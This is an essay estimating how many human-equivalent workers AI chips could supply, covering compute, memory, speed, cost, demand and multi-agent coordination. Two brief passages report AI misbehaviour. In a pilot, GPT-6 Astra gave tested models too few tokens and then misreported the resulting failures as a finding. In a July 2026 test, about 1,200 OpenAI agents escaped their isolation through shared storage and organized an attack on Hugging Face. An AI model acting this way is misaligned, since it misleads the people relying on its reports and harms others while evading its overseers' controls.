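Researchers estimate the size of a digital workforce by dividing the available compute by the compute one worker needs. They can estimate the available compute fairly well from chip sales and company spending. The compute per worker depends on what they count as a person's work, and reasonable definitions give figures that differ by a factor of several hundred.

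### Three ways to turn chips into workers

In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI's chips could do. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used roughly 44% of them to run models. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, so Epoch AI assumed they ran at 5 to 30% of it, which gave about 10^25 operations a day. Each token from GPT-5 probably took 100 to 600 billion operations. Epoch AI also calculated from the number of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI produced about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the chip-based and message-based estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

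The simplest conversion compares the computing power of chips and human brains. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second per brain, OpenAI's chips could match roughly 100,000 brains.

Tokens can also stand for thoughts. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the thinking of 80 million workers.

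The number of tokens in a workday can also be estimated from finished work. METR has measured how long people take to complete various software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour workday would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

| Basis of comparison | One person's workday | OpenAI's digital workers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
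| Operations in a brain | 2.9 × 10^19 operations | 350,000 |
| Speed of thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Hour-long software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods and got a median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million people.

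Epoch AI described the brain-based figure as about 500 times smaller than its own, but its estimate of 7 million workers is only 70 times the brain-based estimate of 100,000. The comparison also overlooks the length of a workday, because chips that match a brain around the clock can cover three eight-hour shifts. The table therefore gives 350,000 workers instead of 100,000, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

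The rest of the gap comes from what each method assumes about software. To produce text at the speed of human thought, GPT-5 needed about 4 trillion operations per second, over 200 times fewer than the brain estimate. The thinking-speed method counts that much computing power as one full worker. The task method gives fewer workers because GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens on a task as a person's thinking would produce in the same time.

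The task-based figure is probably the most useful because it is based on the work the model completed. However, it covers only software problems, and the ratio varies between kinds of work. GPT-5 could translate a text using far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts. Thinking speed is a more arbitrary measure. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. That forecast used a human thinking speed of 10 words per second, while Epoch AI used 6.3. Using typing speed instead, at around 50 words per minute, would give more than seven times as many workers as Epoch AI's method for the same number of tokens.

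### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

Counting operations leaves out the time chips spend fetching data. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read from memory the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a stored record of the conversation so far.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read them. Many users can share one reading. With 870 users, each with a conversation of about 8,500 tokens, reading the weights and all the conversations takes about 1.3 milliseconds. The rack can therefore produce 870 tokens in about one and a half times the reading time it needs for one.

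Agents make this sharing less effective because they build up long histories. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, the rack's output stops rising at about 130 users instead of 870. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these chips could produce up to 20 billion tokens per second for short conversations but only 500 million for very long ones.

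Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5, so GPT-5's token use gives a rough way to convert these figures into workers. On that basis, the same chips could run 200 million to 2 billion workers if their conversations are short, or 5 million to 54 million if they are long. A figure for workers per chip therefore means little without a description of the work.

Memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. These chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, according to Epoch AI. They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. Making more processors alone would have added few AI chips, because there was hardly any spare memory or packaging.

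### Agents on the chips built through 2027

For this reason, Li and Bye start from memory supply in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026). They estimate how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or equivalents, manufacturers could build with the HBM projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model.

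The world's chips could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. For Claude Fable 5 alone, the range is 30 to 60 million. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. The full range of agents would therefore supply the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would supply the hours of 8 billion full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

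The number of agents per chip comes from tests with real workloads. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds agents until responses become too slow. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 ran 57.5 DeepSeek agents, while the older H200 ran 1.4. Tuning may explain some of this difference, because Nvidia configured the GB300 system and Artificial Analysis configured the H200. If Li and Bye used a rate close to 57.5, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, though each of those chips could run only about one to five frontier agents.

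Agents that work as many hours as 700 million employees may not produce as much. The slowest service level in the benchmark is 20 tokens per second for each agent, or 72,000 tokens an hour. At that speed, an agent that needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks would take 1.4 to 14 hours to do an hour of human work. Agents working the hours of 8 billion people would then produce as much as roughly 0.6 to 5.8 billion people. Faster service would narrow this gap, but each chip could run fewer agents.

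Li and Bye's figures also assume that all the chips run agents. If AI companies used only 44% of them for this, as OpenAI did in 2025, the frontier range would fall to between 60 and 310 million full-time employees. Data centers take time to build, so some of the chips would start running after 2027. Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 7 million workers measures output at one company, while its 2026 figure of 700 million measures hours on chips worldwide, so the difference between them is not a measure of growth.

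### Growth in capacity

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this slower pace continues, growth in total capacity will also slow toward 2.5-fold a year.

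The number of agents that chips can run can grow faster than the number of operations they can perform, because newer chips also have faster memory and better connections to one another. Li found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In the earlier calculation, the number of digital researchers grew 2.5-fold a year, and technology eventually improved by 36% each year. If their number grew 4.6-fold instead, the same formula would give about 66%. But the number of agents probably can't keep growing faster than computing capacity, because once memory is fast enough, the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit again.

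Digital workers are also distributed very differently from people. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. About 10% has gone to China.

### Falling prices and the cost of a finished task

The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling much faster than the number of chips is growing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for a fraction of a cent. They find that the price of DNA sequencing fell only about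 a quarter as fast.

If the price of a digital worker fell this quickly, an employer with a fixed budget could hire 13 times as many each year as the year before. However, benchmark questions are short and easy to grade, and most employers need other kinds of work done. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the posted prices of 3,208 models and found a much slower decline of about 10% a year for the same model and about 52% a year after adjusting for quality. Zhu follows prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which explains at least part of the difference. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data shifts the yearly rate by two thirds of the measured decline.

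Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling, which is the result most relevant to a buyer. Tokens got cheaper, but reasoning models used more of them because they write out long chains of intermediate steps.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). If it needed as many tokens as GPT-5 for an hour of a programmer's work, those tokens would cost $4 to $40, compared with $1 to $10 for GPT-5 in 2025. The higher price is for a model that can do harder work. Employers who need only the abilities of last year's best model can buy them for far less.

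### Work that someone has to redo

Employers also have to consider how much of the work they can use. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models five kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results as they would grade an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. If an employee had submitted any of this work, it would have been sent back or revised.

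Some mistakes were hard to spot without expertise. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clearer.

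Stronger models have not yet changed the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the standard for employees. But Epoch AI had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Epoch AI is a single research organization with exacting standards, and other employers may accept rougher work.

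A report with a serious error may be worth nothing until somebody finds the error, so multiplying 700 million workers by 65% would not correct for these failures. Suppose that checking and repairing an agent's work takes a quarter as long as doing it from scratch. One person could then keep up with four digital workers, and 700 million of them would need 175 million reviewers, more than all the knowledge workers in the United States. As long as most output needs this review, the number of people still limits how much digital labor an economy can use.

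### Whether anyone would hire them

Li and Bye consider demand the main uncertainty. If only a fifth of the compute did paid work at current prices, their main estimate would imply revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. AI developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. That rate is already faster than any company of their size has grown before. If prices keep falling, customers would have to buy many times more work to produce the same revenue.

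So far, AI companies have had more trouble finding chips than customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens was growing about 3.4-fold. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as outstripping supply. But token counts are a poor measure of the value of the work, and Google's total includes the summaries it puts above search results.

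Programmers are among the heaviest AI users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, mostly as input. Epoch AI estimates the output at about a million tokens per employee per day. Under the task-based conversion, that equals between an eighth of a digital worker and slightly more than one per employee. If the world's roughly 30 million software engineers were the only customers for the 140 to 700 million frontier workers, each engineer would have to keep 5 to 23 of them busy full-time.

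Most of the demand would therefore have to come from other kinds of work, where customers may not want the best models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Cheaper models could serve some of these customers. The weak-link argument also suggests that each additional agent would add less value if physical work and human decisions didn't keep up.

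If the supply of agents exceeded demand, prices would probably fall and the chips would keep running. Once a company has paid for its chips, it earns more by running them than by switching them off, as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. But low prices would give the company less reason to order more chips. Weak demand might therefore do little to reduce the number of agents in 2027 but still slow its growth for years afterward.

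## How fast a digital worker can think, and what it waits for

Li and Bye estimate that the world's chips could supply the hours of 140 to 700 million employees. Their estimate treats ten workers for one day as equal to one worker for ten days, which is reasonable for processing a stack of separate invoices. But someone debugging a program chooses each test after seeing the result of the last one, so extra programmers can't run the later tests in advance. Such work finishes sooner only if the worker thinks faster or spends less time waiting.

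### One token at a time

To write a token, chips work through the model's layers in order. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the chips can't compute the hundredth token until they have the ninety-ninth. The time per token therefore limits how fast a single digital worker can think.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out what this time consists of. On a single chip with short conversations, it is the larger of two quantities:

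- reading time = size of the weights / memory bandwidth (the bytes a chip can read per second)
- arithmetic time = operations per token × batch size (the number of conversations served together) / operations per second

The weights of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so it would need 42 milliseconds to read the weights for each token and could write at most 24 tokens per second. It could do this for about 300 conversations at once before the arithmetic took longer than the reading.

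One H100 can't hold that many weights, so providers divide them among several chips. This shortens the reading time, but the chips must now combine their results four times in each of the model's 80 layers. In Erdil's simplest version, with N chips:

time per token = 42 ms / N + 0.64 ms × (√N − 1)

| Chips | Reading | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
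| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 219 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Adding chips beyond 26 makes the model slower. A more detailed calculation with realistic communication delays lowers the maximum speed to about 150 tokens per second, even with weights compressed to half their size.

As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed. Doubling a chip's memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20% when conversations are short. Erdil estimates that speed at a given price rose about 25% per generation across three generations of Nvidia chips, ending with the H100. Li found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, so the number of digital workers has probably grown much faster than the speed of each one.

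A method called speculative decoding partly gets around the fixed order. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and continues from there. The text is statistically the same as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil estimates that if the large model accepts 80% of the guesses, Llama 3.1 405B can go from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar price.

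### What faster thinking costs

A provider can also speed up a model by serving fewer conversations on the same chips, but each customer then pays for a larger share of the chips, and the cost rises steeply at high speeds. In Erdil's model, GPT-4, assuming the design that outside analysts attribute to it, runs economically at 61 tokens per second, with 100 chips serving 213 conversations for $4.53 per million tokens. Its highest speed is 106 tokens per second, with 460 chips serving one conversation. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $2,400 per million tokens, over 500 times as much for 1.7 times the speed.

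The fast modes that companies sell are far from this extreme. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the standard price per token. Anthropic earlier charged up to six times the standard price for the same speedup, when it introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

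Different hardware can run models much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, on chips from Cerebras. Each chip takes up a whole silicon wafer, so more of the communication stays within a chip. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Ultrafast costs three times the standard price for GPT-6.2 Astra, rising to six times from March 2027.

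Companies used to consider a model fast enough if it could keep up with a human reader, a standard that Epoch AI calls obsolete now that models work as agents. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, read at roughly 240 and, by Epoch AI's figure, think at about 380. Converting words to tokens at 1.3 tokens per word lets us compare these speeds with those of models from the second half of 2026. Artificial Analysis measured the speeds of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The fast-mode figure comes from live traffic at Vercel, which routes requests to AI models.

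| | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Human reading | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Human thought | 8.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 54 | 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 62 | 7.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | Up to 90 |

A model that writes seven times as fast as a person thinks doesn't necessarily finish a task seven times sooner. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on an hour-long software task. Writing that many tokens takes between 27 minutes and four and a half hours at 62 tokens per second, and 2 to 22 minutes at 750.

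A model can save more time by using fewer tokens than by generating them faster. Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* compares Claude models on a set of difficult tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting scored 49 and took an average of 21.8 minutes per task. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 54 at its lowest effort setting and took 5.5 minutes. That is about four times as fast, with better results, whereas fast mode is at most 2.5 times as fast. These times cover only the model's output and exclude any time it spends waiting for other software.

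### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same is true of projects. If thinking takes a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, then:

speedup of the project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain. The project then takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even instant thinking would make it no more than 10 times faster.

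| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

This is the weak-link formula at σ = 0.5, with shares of time in place of shares of spending. The bottom row shows how much small amounts of waiting matter. Reducing waiting from 10% of a project to 1% does little for a worker who thinks at human speed, but it lets a worker who thinks 100 times faster finish in less than a fifth of the time.

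In software work, much of the waiting is for computers to compile code (translate it into a form they can run) and test it. In science, it is for experiments, some of which take months. Digital workers also wait for people. If someone takes 12 hours to answer a question, a worker running at 750 tokens per second could write 32 million tokens in the meantime, about as many as a person thinks in 135 working days.

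### Ways to wait less

Amdahl's law takes the division between thinking and waiting as given. People who expect very fast progress reply that today's division reflects human speeds. When a project takes 100 days, nobody tries very hard to remove 10 days of waiting. But if workers think 100 times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 0.9, and waiting makes up over 90% of the project. If those workers then cut the waiting to 2 days, the project would take 2.9 days, about 34 times faster than the original.

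Some waits exist only because people designed the tools for human users. OpenAI reworked the software its models use to operate a computer. This change and the more efficient GPT-6 Astra together made tasks on one benchmark run 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also expects faster models to change how its researchers work. They often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. With Ultrafast, they could fit several rounds into a workday. This works if the model's own output takes up most of the night, but a faster model won't shorten experiments that themselves need eight hours of computing.

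Workers can also replace slow tests with simulations. An engineer can try a thousand wing shapes on a computer and build only the best one. This saves time only if the simulation is accurate enough, and checking that requires real tests, at least at first.

Another option is to start later steps before the earlier ones have finished, much as speculative decoding does with tokens. Suppose each experiment takes a day, and a worker can guess its result correctly 80% of the time. The worker could start five experiments at once, each designed on the assumption that the guesses about the earlier ones are right. By the formula for speculative decoding, an average of 3.4 of the five would turn out to be useful:

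(1 − 0.8^5) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.4

The project would advance 3.4 times as fast but need five times as much equipment. If the worker guessed right only half the time, five experiments would produce as much progress as 1.9. Starting ahead therefore works best when results are predictable and experiments provide the least information.

### The attacks on HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports how long two research projects took. One examined HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message) meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years as a candidate for a US standard. An Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this type of cryptography then had several agents running Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, look for weaknesses. In about 60 hours, and for about $100,000, they found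 an attack, developed it and checked that it worked. Because of the attack, HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to provide the intended security.

Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but the agents didn't necessarily work 290 times as fast as the reviewers. The reviewers had other candidates to examine and other jobs to do, and it is unclear how many hours they spent on HAWK. Anthropic also says the researcher and the model worked on the attack over a week, so the calendar time may have been almost three times the 60 hours.

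HAWK is also an unusually favorable case for fast workers, because every experiment runs on a computer and anyone can check the attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers a secret key. The agents still had to do some waiting. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the published attack takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, even for the smallest version of HAWK. At most 16 such runs would fit in 60 hours, one after another.

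Having several agents also helped. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed it worked. A single agent, even a faster one, might have abandoned the idea.

Checking took much longer in the second project, an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The model found the attack in about a week. But the attack is far too slow for anyone to run in full, so two researchers had to check the reasoning, which took almost a month. If the model had found the attack instantly, the project would have taken about 30 days instead of 37, only 1.2 times faster. Anthropic expects checking to become a bottleneck for cryptography in general. Results that a computer can verify, like the attack on HAWK, would avoid much of this delay.

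The model also needed someone to redirect it. A few hours after the researcher asked for an attack on this version of AES, it was still looking for easy ones. The next morning it proposed switching to a different cipher. Short messages corrected it both times, but until they arrived, a faster model would only have done more of the wrong work.

### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

Running faster doesn't raise the cost of a task in Hanson's scenario, but it does with current AI models. In an hour, a copy of Claude Fable 5.2 in fast mode can write 2.5 times as many tokens as a standard copy, at twice the price per token, so it costs five times as much to run. The same money would pay for five standard copies, which together write twice as much as the fast one.

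For research, the better choice depends on λ, the exponent that measures how much researchers lose by working at the same time. Five copies produce 5^λ times as many ideas as one:

| λ | Five standard copies | One fast copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |

The two options are equally good when λ is about 0.57. If Ultrafast made GPT-6.2 Astra 14 times faster, as OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol, the fast copy would be better for λ below about 0.71. At the higher price planned for March 2027, this threshold would fall to about 0.6. These values are within the range growth economists use, so neither option is clearly better for research as a whole.

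The comparison assumes that the fast copy never waits. If half of a project's time is spent waiting, a copy that thinks 2.5 times as fast finishes the project only 1.4 times as fast, and its owner still pays double for every token.

A single copy is too slow for very large searches. The model wrote about a billion tokens while working on AES, which would have taken one copy more than six months at 60 tokens per second, or 15 days at 750. Finishing in a week took the output of about 28 copies at 60 tokens per second, although one copy might not have needed to write so much.

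How much buyers will pay for speed depends on whether a person is waiting. Erdil found that the speeds companies offered in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token about eight times as much when it came twice as fast. If customers had that preference, almost all of them would choose fast mode at double the price. But Anthropic recommends standard speed for long tasks that agents do alone, and fast mode for work such as live debugging, where a programmer waits for each answer.

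## Whether many copies can work together

The digital workers in Li and Bye's estimate would match the output of 140 to 700 million full-time employees only if they lost no more time to coordination than people do. An operating system, for example, has thousands of parts that must fit together, and human teams spend much of their time making them fit.

### What limits human teams

Fred Brooks managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s and wrote about it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule known as Brooks's law. New people need training from colleagues who are already behind, some of the work can't be divided, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

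If everyone on a project has to talk to everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 links between them:

- 10 people: 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 links
- 1,000 people: 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 links

If each link takes five minutes a day, someone on the team of 10 spends 45 minutes a day talking to colleagues, while someone on the team of 1,000 would need 83 hours a day.

Managers make large organizations possible by removing most of these links. The 1,000 people could form 100 teams of 10, with the team leaders meeting in groups of 10 and the heads of those groups meeting in a single group. That leaves 4,995 links, 1% of the original number. But a message between two people in distant teams passes through four others, any of whom may leave out an important detail.

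Researchers also waste effort when they make the same discoveries, which is part of what the duplication penalty λ measures. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Economists have little direct evidence on λ by itself, so the values of 0.75 and 1 in the growth calculations are closer to assumptions than to measurements. Digital researchers could have a lower λ than people, because copies of one researcher may repeat each other's ideas more often.

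### Why copies might cooperate better

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copied emulations could cooperate far better than people. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, it would start a copy from that moment and delete the copy afterward, so every task would get a rested, interested worker. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the group could save a new state once the emulation had learned what the job required. It could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student and copy it to make the next generation.

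Shared motives would also help copies work together. The group could test a saved emulation's loyalties exhaustively, since every copy would start with the same ones, and delete each copy before experience changed its values. Copies could then trust one another without contracts or courts. In Hanson's example of the contract lawyer, wages fall because her rivals can't agree to limit their numbers. A superorganism could keep such an agreement and earn more from its skills.

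Companies already run AI models somewhat like this. Each session starts from the same weights and usually ends when the job is done. But agents with the same aims can still have different information, because each sees only its own part of the work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument about companies in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025). He argues that people think too much about how smart each AI will be and overlook what a firm gains when it can copy and merge its workers. A chief executive today sees only a small part of a large company. An automated firm could put a copy of its best manager in every team, with the same judgment and the same knowledge of the firm's plans. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) goes further and suggests that general AI may arrive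 as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model.

Copies of one model can also hand over their work more completely than people can. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) points out that an agent can pass on an entire codebase or an unfinished derivation, while a person has to summarize. But the other agents still have to read it. If 1,000 agents each write 20 tokens per second, every agent would have about 72 million tokens an hour to read from the others. Long histories also reduce the number of agents a chip can run. Large groups of agents will therefore still need summaries and managers, though perhaps fewer than people do.

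### Shared blind spots

Organizations benefit from people being good at different things. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese article about the work of Imas and colleagues, describes their test of 100 people in six fields, including mathematics, science and economics. A person's score in one field predicted almost nothing about their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

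A second copy of a model adds no new strengths. Imas and colleagues illustrate this with coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. Their product needs both skills, so the weaker one counts heavily, and a team of only coders or only writers has a competence of just 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI with a competence of 1.69, the average for everyone in the example working alone, stays at 1.69 even when a firm runs a thousand copies, well below the mixed human team.

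This result depends partly on the assumption that only one kind of AI exists. A real firm could combine models from several developers, though it would then lose some of the advantages of identical copies.

Copies that make the same mistakes are also poor at checking one another. If two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), a standard statistical formula gives the number of independent opinions that N copies are worth:

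independent opinions = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

When ρ is 0.2, ten copies are equivalent to 3.6 independent opinions, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 5. Adding more copies cannot raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 5. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate such losses from a small trial. Some teams have a ceiling like this one, while in others each new agent keeps adding some independent evidence.

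Agents can also spread errors by talking to each other. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. Imas and colleagues recount that the agents exchanged 70,000 messages, developed false beliefs about how OpenAI was grading the test, and organized a 700-agent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So large numbers of agents can coordinate without a system designed for it, but their work may be useless or harmful to the people who assigned it.

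### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The most systematic comparison of agent teams comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, with each model working alone and in four types of team. In the simplest type, agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without checking them. The others had a lead agent, discussion between agents, or both. The teams and the single agents had the same total budget of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

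| Work | Best type of team, compared with one agent | Worst type of team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% more successful | 57% more successful |
| Web research | 9% more | 35% less |
| Office tasks | 6% more | 11% less |
| Command-line tasks | 2% more | 19% less |
| Repairing software | 2% less | 15% less |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% less | 70% less |

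Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. With a lead agent, teams succeeded at 63% of these tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe and puts the stone in place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see both. Only a third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up steps the team needed for planning.

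Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and coordination took just as much work. If this pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though people will also assign harder tasks.

Kim and colleagues report that unchecked teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent. But the first figure is an estimate of the extra computation that coordination failures caused, and the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks each. The contrast between financial analysis and planning is probably too large for these limits to explain.

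Anthropic found an even larger benefit in its own research system, in which a lead agent sends others to search for information. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* reports that a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 agents did 90.2% better on Anthropic's internal research tasks than Opus 4 alone. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives the example of listing every board member of the 65 information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. One agent must search the companies one by one, while a team can search many at once. But the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work well.

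Agents can also build something whose parts have to fit together. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor. Carlini did not supervise the copies while they worked, but they relied on tests and a shared workspace that he had built first.

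According to sahilds1 (2026) in *Link*, the result still had problems that Carlini couldn't fix. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might write. Compilers are also a favorable case, because programmers have agreed for decades on what one should do and how to divide it into parts. With a new product, the agents would have to settle those questions first.

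Even when each step depends on the last, agents can overlap some of their work. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) arranges agents in a chain, like workers on an assembly line, and lets each one start as soon as the previous agent has finished its first step. If A agents take S steps each, the chain finishes faster than it would if each agent waited for the previous one to finish everything:

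speedup = A·S / (S + A − 1)

For 64 agents with 64 steps each, the formula gives the chain a speedup of about 32 over the same agents taking turns. With the same number of steps, the chain got 73.5% of the problems right on a mathematics contest. However, a single agent that could solve the problem in 64 steps would finish in about half the time the chain needs.

### What each extra agent adds

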